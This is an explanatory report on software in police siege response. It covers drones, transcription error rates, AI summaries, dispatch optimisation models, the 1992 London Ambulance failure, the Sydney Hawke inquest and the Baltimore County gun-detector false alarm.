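The New York police policy *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) allows drones to give visual assistance when someone has taken hostages or barricaded themselves in. One model, the Brinc Lemur, is small enough to fly indoors and has ordinary and thermal cameras, a spotlight, a loudspeaker and a microphone. Police can also fit it with a device for breaking glass. It sends video to officers' phones and to some command centres, so a commander several kilometres away could see into a room. A negotiator could talk through its loudspeaker. Another indoor model,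 the DJI Avata, does not stream video. Its pilot flies it using goggles, and everyone else has to rely on the pilot's description, much as commanders at the Lindt Café relied on the officer at the listening post.

The New York Police Department keeps drone video for 39 months. It flew drones 6,546 times in the first half of 2025, according to StateScoop's *Report NYPD drone flights increase with little public oversight*. Most of those flights sent a drone to an emergency call ahead of officers, and few can have been to sieges.

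An indoor drone might have helped in Sydney, where police never had a camera inside the café. But drones are noisy and hard to hide, and a gunman who has told police to keep back may treat one as the start of an assault.

In February 2026 the department announced a new version of its central system. It would let a supervisor at a scene watch live drone video and see where the drone is in relation to the incident, according to the NYPD's *Commissioner Tisch Announces New Strategies to Keep New Yorkers Safe* (2026). Officers near the stronghold could then see the same pictures as the command centre, if they had time to look.

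### What analysts send to a barricade

At a 2026 conference, John Woosnam described what analysts can do when someone barricades himself in a building. Woosnam spent 17 years on the crisis negotiation team in Las Vegas and now heads the company Intelligent Police Solutions. His talk, reported in Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, drew on real incidents, but he gave no figures on how often the analysts' work changed an outcome.

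The tactical team first wants to know about weapons. Analysts can search old reports for mentions of guns, and check firearm registrations and permits where these exist. They also look up the property's layout and who may be inside. Records of earlier police calls may show that the suspect's girlfriend often stays there, even though official records list her at another address.

Negotiators need different information. They want to know why the crisis is happening now, which may be because of a recent separation, a debt, a court case, gambling or drugs. They also want to know about the person's relationships, where a bare fact can mislead them. For example, a negotiator who knows only that a man has four children might mention them to start a friendly conversation, which could make him angrier if he has just lost custody of them.

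Recordings can correct the written record. A report may call someone "agitated", but video from an earlier arrest shows whether he was frightened or violent, and perhaps whether he reacted badly to male officers. A 911 recording can reveal a child in the background. In one recording that Woosnam played, the caller was close to tears at the start and calmer by the end.

Analysts in Las Vegas had to learn how quickly negotiators needed this information. Before the city had a real-time crime centre, its fusion centre, an intelligence office, offered to support the negotiators. Its analysts were used to preparing full, carefully checked files for detectives. By the time a file arrived, the negotiators had usually found the information themselves, and they eventually stopped asking the centre for help.

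The two groups then changed the process so that analysts still assessed and checked each piece of information, but sent it as soon as they had it. Woosnam recommends sending information about weapons, threats and possible victims first, then information about relationships and recent stress. Both sets should go out as short summaries, each with its source and date, and the original documents should be available for anyone who wants to read further.

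The detectives in Sydney could have sent Monis's name this way, marked as an unconfirmed suspicion. Some of what analysts send early will turn out to be wrong, so the "unconfirmed" label has to stay attached as the information moves from one officer to the next.

Woosnam's example of a stolen rifle shows what can happen without the label. Analysts find an old report that somebody stole a hunting rifle from the man now inside the building. The tactical team should hear about it, because he may have bought another. But "subject owns hunting rifle" would be a misleading summary, because the report shows only that he used to own one.

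### Turning speech into text

An automatic transcript would let analysts search emergency calls and radio traffic by word instead of listening to everything again, which could save hours in a long siege. The transcript's reliability would depend on how often the software gets words wrong.

Researchers usually measure this by word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with one made by a person and count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, then divide the total by the number of words in the human transcript:

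WER = (S + D + I) / N

*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of automatic transcription of audio from police body-worn cameras. Compared with a human transcript of 484 words, the software substituted 84 words, deleted 46 and inserted 27, a total of 157 errors, or 32%. The sample is tiny. Running the audio through speech-enhancement software first made the transcripts worse.

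Speech recognition systems make many errors when transcribing police radio. In *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two widely available systems, Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, on about two hours of radio traffic from each of Baltimore and Chicago. Error rates ranged from 34% to 44%, even though the researchers did not count differences of format, such as "ten four" and "10-4", as errors. The recordings are noisy, the messages are short, and officers use codes and local names that were rare in the systems' training data.

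In *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected about 62,000 transmissions from Chicago and found that police radio is difficult for both people and software to transcribe. A commander who turned the software off would still be relying on people who can mishear.

But the software's mistakes can be harder to notice than a person's. A person who cannot make out a message may leave a gap, while a speech model tends to fill it with a likely phrase. In Baltimore, one system transcribed the call sign "charlie 22" as "are they playing too". In Chicago, it turned the acknowledgement "10-4" into "I am looking for". It once put two Chinese characters in front of the single word "citywide". An officer would probably reject the Chinese characters, but might accept "I am looking for" as part of a real message.

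Hiding or highlighting transcripts with low confidence scores is a sensible safeguard, but it can miss many errors. Chaparala and colleagues tested a version that filtered transcripts by the probability each system assigned to its own words, which was often high even when the words were wrong. The filter removed less than two of the roughly 24 hours of audio in each test, and in three of the four tests the remaining transcripts were hardly any more accurate.

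The researchers then used a language model, software trained to predict and produce text, to judge whether each transcript sounded like something the police would say. This check removed about a third of the Baltimore transcripts, but around 33% of the words in the rest were still wrong. A wrong call sign is just as plausible as the right one, and a model that processes only the text cannot tell them apart.

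*Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data* (Molloy, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared Whisper's automatic transcripts with 25,893 human transcripts from Baltimore. Whisper missed "10", "4", "9" and "adam" especially often. The numbers form part of common radio codes, and "adam" stands for the letter A. During a siege, officers need numbers and letters to identify units, flats and vehicles. An average error rate would not show this problem, because the software may do well on ordinary conversation and badly on the words a commander needs to work out who is where.

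Medical researchers have run into the same problem. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) found that errors across a whole emergency medical conversation did not always reflect errors in the symptoms. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) had clinicians judge how much each mistake in a transcript would matter to a patient. Police could judge mistakes in transcripts of siege recordings in a similar way. Dropping "no" from "he has no gun" could send officers in expecting to be shot at, so it matters far more than dropping "the" from "he has the gun".

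Training on police audio helps somewhat. When Chaparala and colleagues trained the better system on transcripts that had passed the language model's check, its error rate fell from 34% to 31% in Chicago and from 36% to 35% in Baltimore. Repeating the process made little further difference, and they suspected that the transcripts were becoming more plausible but not more accurate. Training on one city's radio did not reliably help with another's, so a police force buying such a product would want to test it on its own recordings.

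None of these studies measured how well 911 calls are transcribed. A caller speaking into a phone may be easier to transcribe than an officer on a radio, but a whispering hostage could be much harder. Even a perfect transcript would leave out the tone of voice and background noise that Woosnam wanted negotiators to hear.

Translation adds another step at which meaning can change. A program that translates a transcript starts with any mistakes the transcript contains. It may also turn those mistakes into good English, so an officer who doesn't speak the caller's language has little chance of noticing them.

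### Summaries and video search

A language model writes a summary one likely word at a time, based on the documents and instructions it has been given. This process does not include checking the finished sentences against the documents, although designers can add a separate check. The summary is usually fluent and often correct, but it can go wrong in several ways.

An automatic summary of six hours of recordings has to omit nearly everything, and it may leave out a threat that the captor makes only once, in a quiet voice. People also leave things out, as the officer at the Lindt Café listening post did. Software could at least process every line of a long transcript and produce a new summary when somebody asked a different question, but it could use only the words that the microphone had picked up and the transcription had got right.

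The model can also add claims that the records don't support. If the records mention a man, a rifle and a wife, it may write "he threatened his wife with a rifle", because such sentences are common. Errors from an earlier step make this more likely. If a transcript is garbled, the model may produce a tidy account of what the officer probably meant, and readers no longer see the garbling that might have alerted them to a problem.

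Databases hold years of calls about the same address, including some about people who have since moved away. If a summary omits the dates, the tactical team may think a previous tenant's dog or shotgun is still there.

A summary that loses track of its sources can mislead a commander. Suppose a neighbour tells a 911 operator that she heard two men shouting. The dispatcher puts this in the call record, a patrol officer repeats it over the radio, and an analyst copies it into a briefing. If a summary then says that "multiple reports indicate a second suspect", the commander will think several people have confirmed something only one person heard. Linking every statement to its source would help, as would giving the time of the original report instead of the latest copy. Somebody still has to open the links, which is a lot to ask of a tired commander, so an analyst should probably do the checking.

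In one common design for video search, software turns every image into a long list of numbers, does the same with the words of a search, and returns the images whose numbers are most similar. An officer who types "man in a red jacket" gets a ranked list of pictures even if no such man walked past, unless the software has a similarity cut-off below which it reports nothing. A loose cut-off gives the analyst hundreds of false sightings to look through, but a strict one misses real sightings.

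Police1's *The always-on video era* also warns about poor lighting, bad camera angles and errors in the data attached to a video. For example, a camera with a slow clock could make it seem that a hostage escaped before a shot was fired, when the escape came afterwards. The article's main concern is that the first clip the software finds can become "the story" while important context sits elsewhere in the footage. It recommends that people review anything the software flags, but gives no error rates for searches or summaries. The police radio studies tested only transcripts, so they cannot show how many more mistakes a summary would introduce.

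### Whether more feeds help

More information would not necessarily have helped Inspector Sexton, because several of the failures in Manchester concerned what he did with information he already had. He declared Operation Plato but did not pass this on. An automatic message to the ambulance and fire control rooms would have done that for him, whereas a camera feed would have given him something else to watch. A reminder to review the declaration might also have been useful, although alerts are easy to ignore when there are many of them.

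After the Lindt Café inquest, ASPI's *The future of police command* (2018) similarly argued that police commanders in sieges were receiving far more live video and data, but that nobody had worked out how best to present it. The volume, it warned, could overwhelm them. It suggested headsets that could show commanders in different places the same three-dimensional picture of the scene, but reported no siege in which police had tried them.

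More often, command centres use large screens. In Warner Robins, Georgia, a city of about 90,000 people, the police spent roughly $257,000 on a centre with a video wall that can show 16 high-resolution feeds. The centre's two or three staff, who work from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., would support the commander during a siege.

Those staff would have to watch all 16 feeds, and a siege as long as Bakersfield's would outlast their shift. Captain Eric Gossman told AVNetwork that he might manage two feeds at a desk, while the wall lets staff see everything at once. Displaying every feed doesn't ensure that anyone watches them. The command posts in Sydney also had screens, but nobody was assigned to watch them.

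A new feed is therefore most likely to help if someone is assigned to watch it, knows what the commander needs to hear about, and is allowed to interrupt. This is the best argument for a real-time crime centre, where analysts can search through many irrelevant records and send the commander only what is useful. The commander then depends on the analysts' judgement about what to leave out and, if the analysts start from a software summary, on what the software included.

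The evidence that such centres work comes mostly from everyday crime. A 2019 study by the research organisation RAND examined district centres in Chicago. Its lead author, John Hollywood, told Police1 that the centres had led to faster decisions and a significant drop in crime, especially robberies and burglaries. But the districts had combined the technology with analysts and regular meetings led by commanders, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the technology itself.

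## How software ranks calls and recommends which units go where

Cameras, transcripts and summaries inform a commander, while computer-aided dispatch also recommends what to do. Its first recommendations may come before anyone knows there is a siege.

### From the call to the car

Most dispatch systems follow a similar sequence. Suppose a woman rings to say her neighbour has a gun and won't let his family leave their flat. The call taker types what she says and picks an incident type from a list, which might include "armed person", "domestic dispute" and "concern for welfare".

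A call's type usually sets its starting priority. New South Wales police rank jobs from 1 to 5. Priority 2 is for a serious threat to life or property that is happening now, and officers must respond immediately unless they are already responding to a Priority 1 job (Lee, 2026, *Inquest into the death of Sydney Hawke*). Priority 3 jobs, such as break-ins and noise complaints, wait until nothing more urgent is outstanding. The force's procedures contain no clear-cut rules for choosing a level, and staff are expected to use judgement and common sense.

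The software next looks up the response plan, a list of what the police have decided in advance to send to each type of incident. For an armed person in a flat, the plan might call for two armed units, a supervisor, and an ambulance that waits out of sight. The software then searches for on-duty units that are free or on a less urgent job and have the training and equipment the plan requires.

For each candidate vehicle, the software estimates a travel time from its last reported position and a road map. The map matters because a car 300 metres away on the far side of a railway line may need six minutes to arrive. The software then proposes an assignment, which a dispatcher confirms, changes or rejects. The details go out by radio and to a screen in the vehicle. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for American ambulance crews, who start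 to picture the scene from these details on the way.

A call taker's mistake carries through to the software's recommendation. If the call taker wrongly chooses "domestic dispute", the software may correctly find the nearest ordinary patrol car for a domestic dispute, and nothing on the screen will look wrong. The dispatcher who confirms the recommendation is checking the choice of car, although the error was in the call type.

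### The nearest unit, and when not to send it

The simplest rule is to send the unit with the shortest travel time, which is easy to apply and to defend at an inquest. But Chaiken (1971) proved in *Allocation of Emergency Units* that always sending the closest available unit does not necessarily minimise average travel time, because each unit sent leaves a gap in coverage for the next call.

In *5.3.3 Nonhomogeneous Rectangular City Example*, from Richard Larson and Amedeo Odoni's textbook *Urban Operations Research*, two units share a city, and unit 1 is much closer to the area that produces most of the calls. Splitting the city halfway between them minimises travel time only for the current call. If unit 1 is still handling a call near the halfway line when the next one arrives, that call will probably come from the busy area, and unit 2 will have a long drive.

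The best boundary is therefore nearer to unit 1. In *5.3.4 Optimal Partitioning*, each point on it is about 0.16 miles closer to unit 1 than to unit 2, so unit 2 takes some calls that unit 1 could reach sooner. This result builds on *Response Areas for Two Emergency Units* (1971), in which Carter, Chaiken and Ignall worked out the boundary that minimises average response time. They also showed that a planner can discard some boundaries because another is better on both response time and the balance of work.

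A dispatch program can apply the same idea by adding a penalty to the travel time of any unit whose departure would leave a district uncovered:

cost of sending unit i = travel time of unit i + penalty for the gap it leaves

If the nearest car is four minutes away but is the last one in its district, a two-minute penalty raises its score to six minutes. A car five minutes away with no penalty then ranks first. The caller waits an extra minute so that the district still has a car for later calls.

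Somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and it should probably depend on the incident. If a gunman is shooting, police have good reason to set it to zero for the first cars and restore it for cars that will stand on a cordon for hours. A supervisor may never see the number, so if the extra minute matters, an investigator would have to ask who set the penalty and when.

### Larson's hypercube queueing model

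To set such penalties sensibly or decide how many cars a district needs, planners have to estimate how often each car will be busy. Larson (1973), in *Hypercube Queuing Model for Facility Location and Redistricting in Urban Emergency Services*, gave them a way to calculate this for up to 12 units.

Every unit in the model is either busy (1) or free (0). With three cars, the state 110, read from right to left, means that car 1 is free and cars 2 and 3 are busy. The eight possible states correspond to the corners of a cube. More cars require more dimensions, which is why the model is called a "hypercube". Twelve cars have 2¹², or 4,096, states.

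The planner divides the city into small areas, estimates how often calls come from each, and specifies which car should go first, second and so on. The computer calculates the share of time the system spends in each state. According to *5.4 Hypercube Queueing Model*, from the same textbook, the results include travel times, each unit's workload, and how often units leave their own area to work in another.

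A small example shows how the calculation works. Two cars share a district, calls arrive at random at an average of one an hour, and each call occupies a car for an hour on average. If both cars are busy, a neighbouring district takes the call. Let P₀, P₁ and P₂ be the shares of time with no cars, one car and two cars busy. In the long run, the district must move up from each level as often as it moves back down:

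P₀ = P₁ and P₁ = 2P₂

The 2 is there because two busy cars finish jobs at twice the rate of one. The shares must add up to 1, so P₀ and P₁ are each 40%, and P₂, the share of time when both cars are busy, is 20%.

Suppose a siege takes one of the cars for the night. The remaining car is busy half the time, so the chance that a caller finds no car free rises from 20% to 50%. A police force could do this calculation for its own districts before a siege and decide where to borrow cars. The hypercube model is a planning tool, and a dispatcher would not use it to choose a car for a particular call.

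The original model works less well when a police force is permanently short of cars. Xing, Zhu and Xie (2023), in *Generalized Hypercube Queueing Models with Overlapping Service Regions*, argue that classing units as "busy" or "free" gives too little information when every unit is busy and calls are piling up. Their model counts the calls waiting for each unit and lets neighbouring units share some areas, a practice the Atlanta police had begun to adopt because of staff shortages.

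Using the city's 911 data, Xing and colleagues calculated that a better rule for sharing calls in one central zone would cut the workload imbalance by about 20% without extra staff. This figure comes from a model, so it does not show what happened on the street. Both their version of the model and the original treat all calls as equally urgent, which is a serious limitation for anyone planning for sieges.

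### Closing a cordon

At a siege, the police need to send several units to several places at once. Choosing the best way to match units to places is called the assignment problem. In this invented example, a building has three exits and three units are on their way. The table gives each unit's travel time to each exit in minutes.

| Unit | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
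| B | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 |

A dispatcher might take the exits in order and send the nearest free unit to each. Unit A reaches exit 1 in two minutes. Unit B is then the nearest free unit to exit 2 and takes eight minutes to get there, while unit C reaches exit 3 in five. The cordon closes after eight minutes, when B arrives.

It could close after five minutes if A went to exit 2 (three minutes), B to exit 1 (three minutes) and C to exit 3 (five minutes). No arrangement can do better, because no unit can reach exit 3 in less than five minutes. The first plan sent A to exit 1, where B could have arrived only a minute later than A, and left no other unit that could reach exit 2 quickly.

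With three units there are six arrangements, and a person could check them all. Ten units and ten posts can be matched in more than 3.6 million ways, but a computer does not need to try each one. It can set a time limit, cross out every journey that takes longer, and test whether each exit can still have its own unit. The test fails with a four-minute limit because no unit can reach exit 3 in time, but succeeds with a five-minute limit.

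The standard version of the assignment problem minimises total travel time. Here that gives the same answer as closing the cordon as early as possible, but the two aims can conflict. If two units reach their posts after one and seven minutes, their total travel time is lower than if both arrive after five minutes, but the cordon stays open two minutes longer. A commander worried about an escape would normally want the earliest closing time.

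Even then, the table leaves out most of what an experienced officer would ask about. Suppose exit 1 faces the gunman's window, so only armed officers with ballistic shields can stand there, and unit B has neither the weapons nor the training. The best remaining plan is then the one the dispatcher started with, which closes the cordon after eight minutes and loses the whole three-minute gain.

Software can allow for this if somebody marks the journey from B to exit 1 as forbidden. A computer can hold training records fairly reliably because they change slowly, but a line of fire changes whenever the gunman moves to another window, and an officer at the scene may be the first to know.

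The five-minute plan also leaves exit 1 open a minute longer than the other plan. That would be a bad trade-off if hostages were likely to run out of that door with the gunman behind them. The calculation weights every exit equally unless a person specifies otherwise.

### Intercepting someone who has left

If the cordon closes too late, the police may have to catch someone on the road without knowing which way he went. *Performance assessment of vehicle interdiction strategies in a simulation based environment* (2023) considers a similar problem, in which a car flees from a known location, such as a robbed bank. Police can wait at important junctions or drive routes that pass through several of them. Including these routes greatly increases the number of possible plans.

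Control room staff have a few minutes at most to choose where to position units to intercept a fugitive, according to *Simulation-optimization for fugitive interception* (van Droffelaar, 2025), a doctoral thesis funded by the Dutch police's artificial intelligence laboratory. Van Droffelaar's program simulates many possible escape routes. A genetic algorithm then scores sets of police positions by how many routes they block, and combines and alters the better sets over many rounds. It usually finds a good set much faster than an exact search would, but it may not find the best one.

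She compared the program's choices with the actual police positions in three raids on cash machines in Germany, after which the suspects fled towards the Netherlands.

| Raid | Police units | Simulated routes blocked by the real positions | Simulated routes blocked by the program's positions | Units the program needed for that result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 57% | 88% | 8 |
| Second | 16 | 85% | 100% | 11 |
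| Third | 22 | 94% | 100% | 7 |

These are percentages of simulated routes and don't directly measure arrests. The comparison also favours the program, which chose its positions to block the same routes van Droffelaar then used to score them. The police were trying to catch real people and knew things about the suspects that the program did not.

Part of the apparent reduction in cars comes from assuming that one car on a route always sees and stops the suspect. In practice, he may slip past in traffic, and officers usually need several vehicles to box him in. Van Droffelaar suggests allowing for missed sightings. If each car had an 80% chance of catching someone on its route, a second car on the same road would raise the chance to 96%, so the second car would no longer look redundant. She also left out suspects who swap vehicles, split up, or turn round when they hear sirens.

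A more modest use of the program, warning staff about gaps in coverage, seems better supported. In the third raid the police had 22 cars in position, but the simulation showed two border crossings that none of them covered. Staff can check such a warning on a map in seconds, and it is useful even if they ignore the plan the program recommends. Van Droffelaar wants much more testing before a control room relies on the program, including randomised trials on low-risk cases such as people with unpaid fines.

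### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service began running its whole control room on a new dispatch system. Managers had decided that staff would use only the computer's assignments. Over the next two days calls disappeared, more than one ambulance arrived at the same incident, and other ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

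South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) concluded that the computer had worked as designed on those two days. But the design needed nearly perfect information about where every ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews' updates came late or not at all, and the communications network was overloaded.

The errors then compounded. When the computer had the wrong position for an ambulance, it produced warnings that staff had to deal with by hand. As delays grew, callers rang again to ask where their ambulance was, which added to the work. The inquiry found that neither day was exceptionally busy for emergencies, and that most of the increase in calls came from these repeat calls and from unnoticed duplicates.

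Experienced staff might have repaired some of the damage, but managers had also rearranged the control room. People sat in unfamiliar places without paper records, away from the colleagues they used to solve problems with. On 4 November the system did crash, because of a minor programming error. Nobody had properly tested the switch to the backup, and staff went back to pen and paper.

The inquiry put much of the responsibility on management. Managers had ignored or rejected advice that the timetable was too tight, and the service's board kept accepting assurances without commissioning a full independent review. The inquiry found no direct evidence for managers' claim that ambulance crews had deliberately misused the system. The board's chairman resigned when the report came out. The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had attributed a death to a late ambulance, although newspapers had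 linked the breakdown to patients' deaths.

The software went out of use long ago, but a siege could create similar conditions. Officers leave their cars, change jobs without updating their status, and fill the radio channel. The dispatch computer's information may therefore be least reliable for the area around the stronghold, just when police most want to know who is free.

### The death of Sydney Hawke

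A dispatch system can also go wrong by recommending too little. Sydney Hawke was in his eighties and lived alone in Bankstown, Sydney. At 5.41 p.m. on 4 July 2024, a neighbour rang the emergency number. Hawke had fallen a couple of weeks earlier, the neighbour had not seen him for two days, and he was not answering his door.

Staff entered the job at 5.46 p.m. as Priority 2. Two minutes later the duty officer, Inspector Nathan Green, read the summary on the system and decided that the job did not meet the definition of Priority 2. It became Priority 3 at 5.51. The neighbour rang again at 6.55. Police arrived at 12.27 p.m. the next day, almost 19 hours after the first call. They found Hawke on the bathroom floor, barely breathing, and could not save him.

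Green told the inquest that he downgraded the job mainly because nothing suggested an immediate danger to life. He also mentioned the force's response-time target for Priority 2 jobs, which would have been harder to meet if the category included a job that didn't belong there. Such a target creates an awkward incentive, because downgrading a job improves the figures without getting a car to anyone sooner. Lee, the deputy state coroner who held the inquest, nevertheless found that Green had followed the procedures and that the decision was not unreasonable.

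Radio dispatchers reported between 52 and 71 outstanding jobs during the night, usually giving only the total. A home invasion, a brawl and an armed robbery had each occupied several police cars, and staffing was at about 64% of the authorised level.

The dispatch software was little help in choosing among jobs with the same priority. After an officer opened and closed a job, the list could jump back to the top or change order. The screens in cars showed four or five jobs at a time. Dispatchers could sort jobs by time and type, but could not flag one that needed attention sooner. A sergeant who supervised crews the next morning said she had looked at perhaps two-thirds of the list, without reading every description.

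People also disagreed about who was supposed to choose the next job. When crews finished a job, they radioed for another, and some thought the dispatcher would give them the most urgent one. The dispatchers' managers said dispatchers weren't trained to allocate jobs and that the decision was up to local police. Supervisors shared the task of reviewing the list but had plenty of other work. As a result, no one was clearly responsible for the order in which jobs were assigned.

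Lee identified the unprecedented demand and reduced staffing as the main causes of the delay. Hawke had suffered a brain haemorrhage that would most likely have killed him anyway, so his death should not be attributed to the software. With earlier help, though, he might have had palliative care and time with his family.

Lee made no recommendation about the software because he had heard no evidence on whether the police could change it or what else a change might break. He did recommend that the force determine whether it could give officers useful guidance on choosing between jobs of equal priority. The force had said such work was already 80% complete, but Lee made the recommendation anyway, partly because a government agency must report within six months on what it will do about a coroner's recommendation.

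The force has since introduced a tool that shows commanders a live count of outstanding jobs across the region. This could help them send more staff, but a total would not have shown anyone that an elderly man had stopped answering his door.

### Artificial intelligence on the phone

Several pilot programmes in American police call centres use software to talk to non-emergency callers, assess how urgent their calls are and route them, according to Ramos, the police chief of Beaumont, California. His article, *Governing AI in emergency communications*, is an opinion piece that names no pilots and gives no figures.

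Ramos writes that a person still answers emergency calls, enters the information, sets the priority and sends an officer, much as in the 1980s. He imagines that a computer dispatcher could one day have officers on their way before the caller has finished speaking. He wants police to introduce artificial intelligence in stages and keep human judgement at the centre of critical decisions.

In May 2025, panels of police and community members discussed what such systems might do. They hoped the systems would ease staff shortages and route calls better, but worried about system failures, misunderstood information, cyberattacks and callers not trusting a computerised voice. Many thought the likely benefits outweighed the risks if police introduced the technology carefully. These are informed opinions about the future, so they cannot show how well any product works.

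Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American emergency medical workers, who raised related concerns about reliability, privacy, legal problems, their own professional autonomy, and software that misses the context of a call. Ambulance crews rely on what the dispatcher sends them to prepare for a scene, as do police going to a possible siege. If software mistakes a hostage-taking for a family argument, the first officers to arrive may park where the hostage-taker can see them from a window.

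The separation between emergency and non-emergency calls is also less reliable than it looks, because a person or a program has to decide which is which. Hawke's neighbour rang the emergency number, but another neighbour might have thought that impolite and used the routine line. A woman with a gunman in the next room might pretend to be calling about a parking complaint because he is listening. The European Union's AI Act treats software that classifies emergency calls or sets dispatch priorities as high-risk, and a program that screens routine calls for urgency does nearly the same thing.

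A pilot can therefore look successful because it handles thousands of parking complaints well. To judge whether it is safe, police would need to follow up the few calls on the routine line that turned out to be emergencies and measure how long each took to reach a person.

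## How software estimates danger and advises negotiators

A dispatch system sends more officers to an armed person than to a missed appointment, so someone has to judge early how dangerous a person is, often from a single phone call. Some police forces and schools use software to help. Weapon detectors search camera images for guns, and threat scores use records to rate how dangerous a person or address is. Researchers have also begun to study whether language models could help negotiators, though much of that work concerns training.

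### Weapon detectors

A weapon detector is usually a neural network, a program that learns patterns from many example pictures, some with guns and some without. It scores each new camera image by how well the image matches the patterns for a gun, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more guns but produces more false alarms.

Baltimore County's public schools, in Maryland, introduced a gun detector from Omnilert in 2023. It searches images from the schools' cameras for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Omnilert's staff review suspicious images and forward any they think show a gun, along with a short video and the camera's location.

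According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the school system's safety staff should either cancel an alert or validate it and notify the police. Principals and other staff receive the alert too, but only for their information.

### The alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The detector flagged him, Omnilert's staff thought the image seemed to show a gun, and the alert went out at 7.04 p.m.

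Three people reviewed the alert: the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a county police officer who works with schools. By 7.06 they had cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who rang the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Police, many with their guns drawn, handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends, according to the students' later lawsuit. They found no gun.

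According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. If so, that doubt had been lost by the time officers set out, much as intelligence can lose its "unconfirmed" label.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated. The Baltimore Banner reported that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone, which made it easy to miss the later text cancelling the alert. The inspector general also concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. Omnilert had earlier blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way he held it.

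The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias. Allen is black, and his grandfather still thinks race played a part. The software does not take race or gender into account, according to The Banner, but a detector can make more mistakes with one group than another without using race as an input. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would be a better test of bias.

### Who answered for the false alarm

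At first, Omnilert and the school system said the detector had worked as intended, and the police said their officers had responded proportionately to the information they had. The superintendent told CBS News that the detector was meant to raise an alert for humans to check (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*).

The inspector general's report put more pressure on the school system, which had to reply in writing by 9 January. Investigators could not confirm that principals had been trained before the detector went into use, because nobody provided attendance logs. They recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The school system accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November.

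On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, the safety director and police officers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The students also claim that the responding officers had a picture of Allen with the crisps but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these allegations. Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and said that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled".

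Three people used their judgement and rejected the alarm within two minutes. But ten minutes later a principal with no formal part in the decision could still start an armed response with one message, while the cancellation was unread on the same phone. So Len Kamdang, one of the students' lawyers, was only partly right to tell Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, that the case was about people who had let AI "substitute for their judgment". A siege command could also act on a cancelled alarm if the alarm reached both command posts and only one of them read the correction.

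### How many alarms are real

Most alarms from a good detector can be false if guns are rare. Suppose a camera system raises one false alarm a day, a real gun appears once in 100 days, and the system catches 95% of real guns. Over 100 days it will raise 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 real ones:

0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is therefore real, even though the system misses only one gun in 20. The reason is the low base rate, which is how common guns are before anyone sees an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the general calculation:

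P(danger | flag) = P(flag | danger) × P(danger) / P(flag)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability of danger given that the software has flagged someone. P(danger) is the base rate. P(flag) is the probability of any flag, right or wrong:

P(flag) = P(flag | danger) × P(danger) + P(flag | no danger) × P(no danger)

Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County's detector produces 12 false positives a day. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so if Engel is right, each camera raises a false alarm about once every two years on average. An engineer could fairly call that rate low, but someone still has to deal with 12 false alarms a day.

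The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to call the police. According to UA.News, the students' side takes this to mean that more than 99% were false. These claims differ slightly, because an alert about a guard's holstered pistol would be correct but would not require a call to the police. Neither figure shows how many guns the cameras missed.

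The Kenwood alert carried a 90% confidence rating, according to the students' complaint. Such ratings usually depend on the pictures used in training, so this one may not mean there was a 90% chance that Allen had a gun. Suppose half of those pictures showed guns, and nine in ten of the pictures that scored 90% did. If only one in 1,000 of the objects the software examined at a school were a gun, a little under 1% of the objects that scored 90% would be guns.

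Human review can greatly improve these odds. In the first example, suppose reviewers reject 98 of the 100 false alarms and pass on 95% of the real ones. The police would then receive two false alarms and 0.9 reports of real guns in 100 days, so roughly 31% of the reports would be real. This benefit disappears if people can act on the original alarm after the reviewers have rejected it.

Detectors also miss guns. In January 2025 a gunman killed a student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, where Omnilert's system did not detect his pistol. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor is suing Omnilert. The company's chief executive said the software had not failed to recognise the gun, because the gun had not been visible to the cameras. A claim that a detector catches 95% of guns may also not count those under coats or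 behind walls, and buyers should ask whether it does.

Maryland has begun a two-year study of weapon detection in its public middle and high schools. According to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), the first year was for meeting local school authorities and documenting which systems they use. The published reports will leave out details about individual schools, so parents may not learn how well their own school's detector works.

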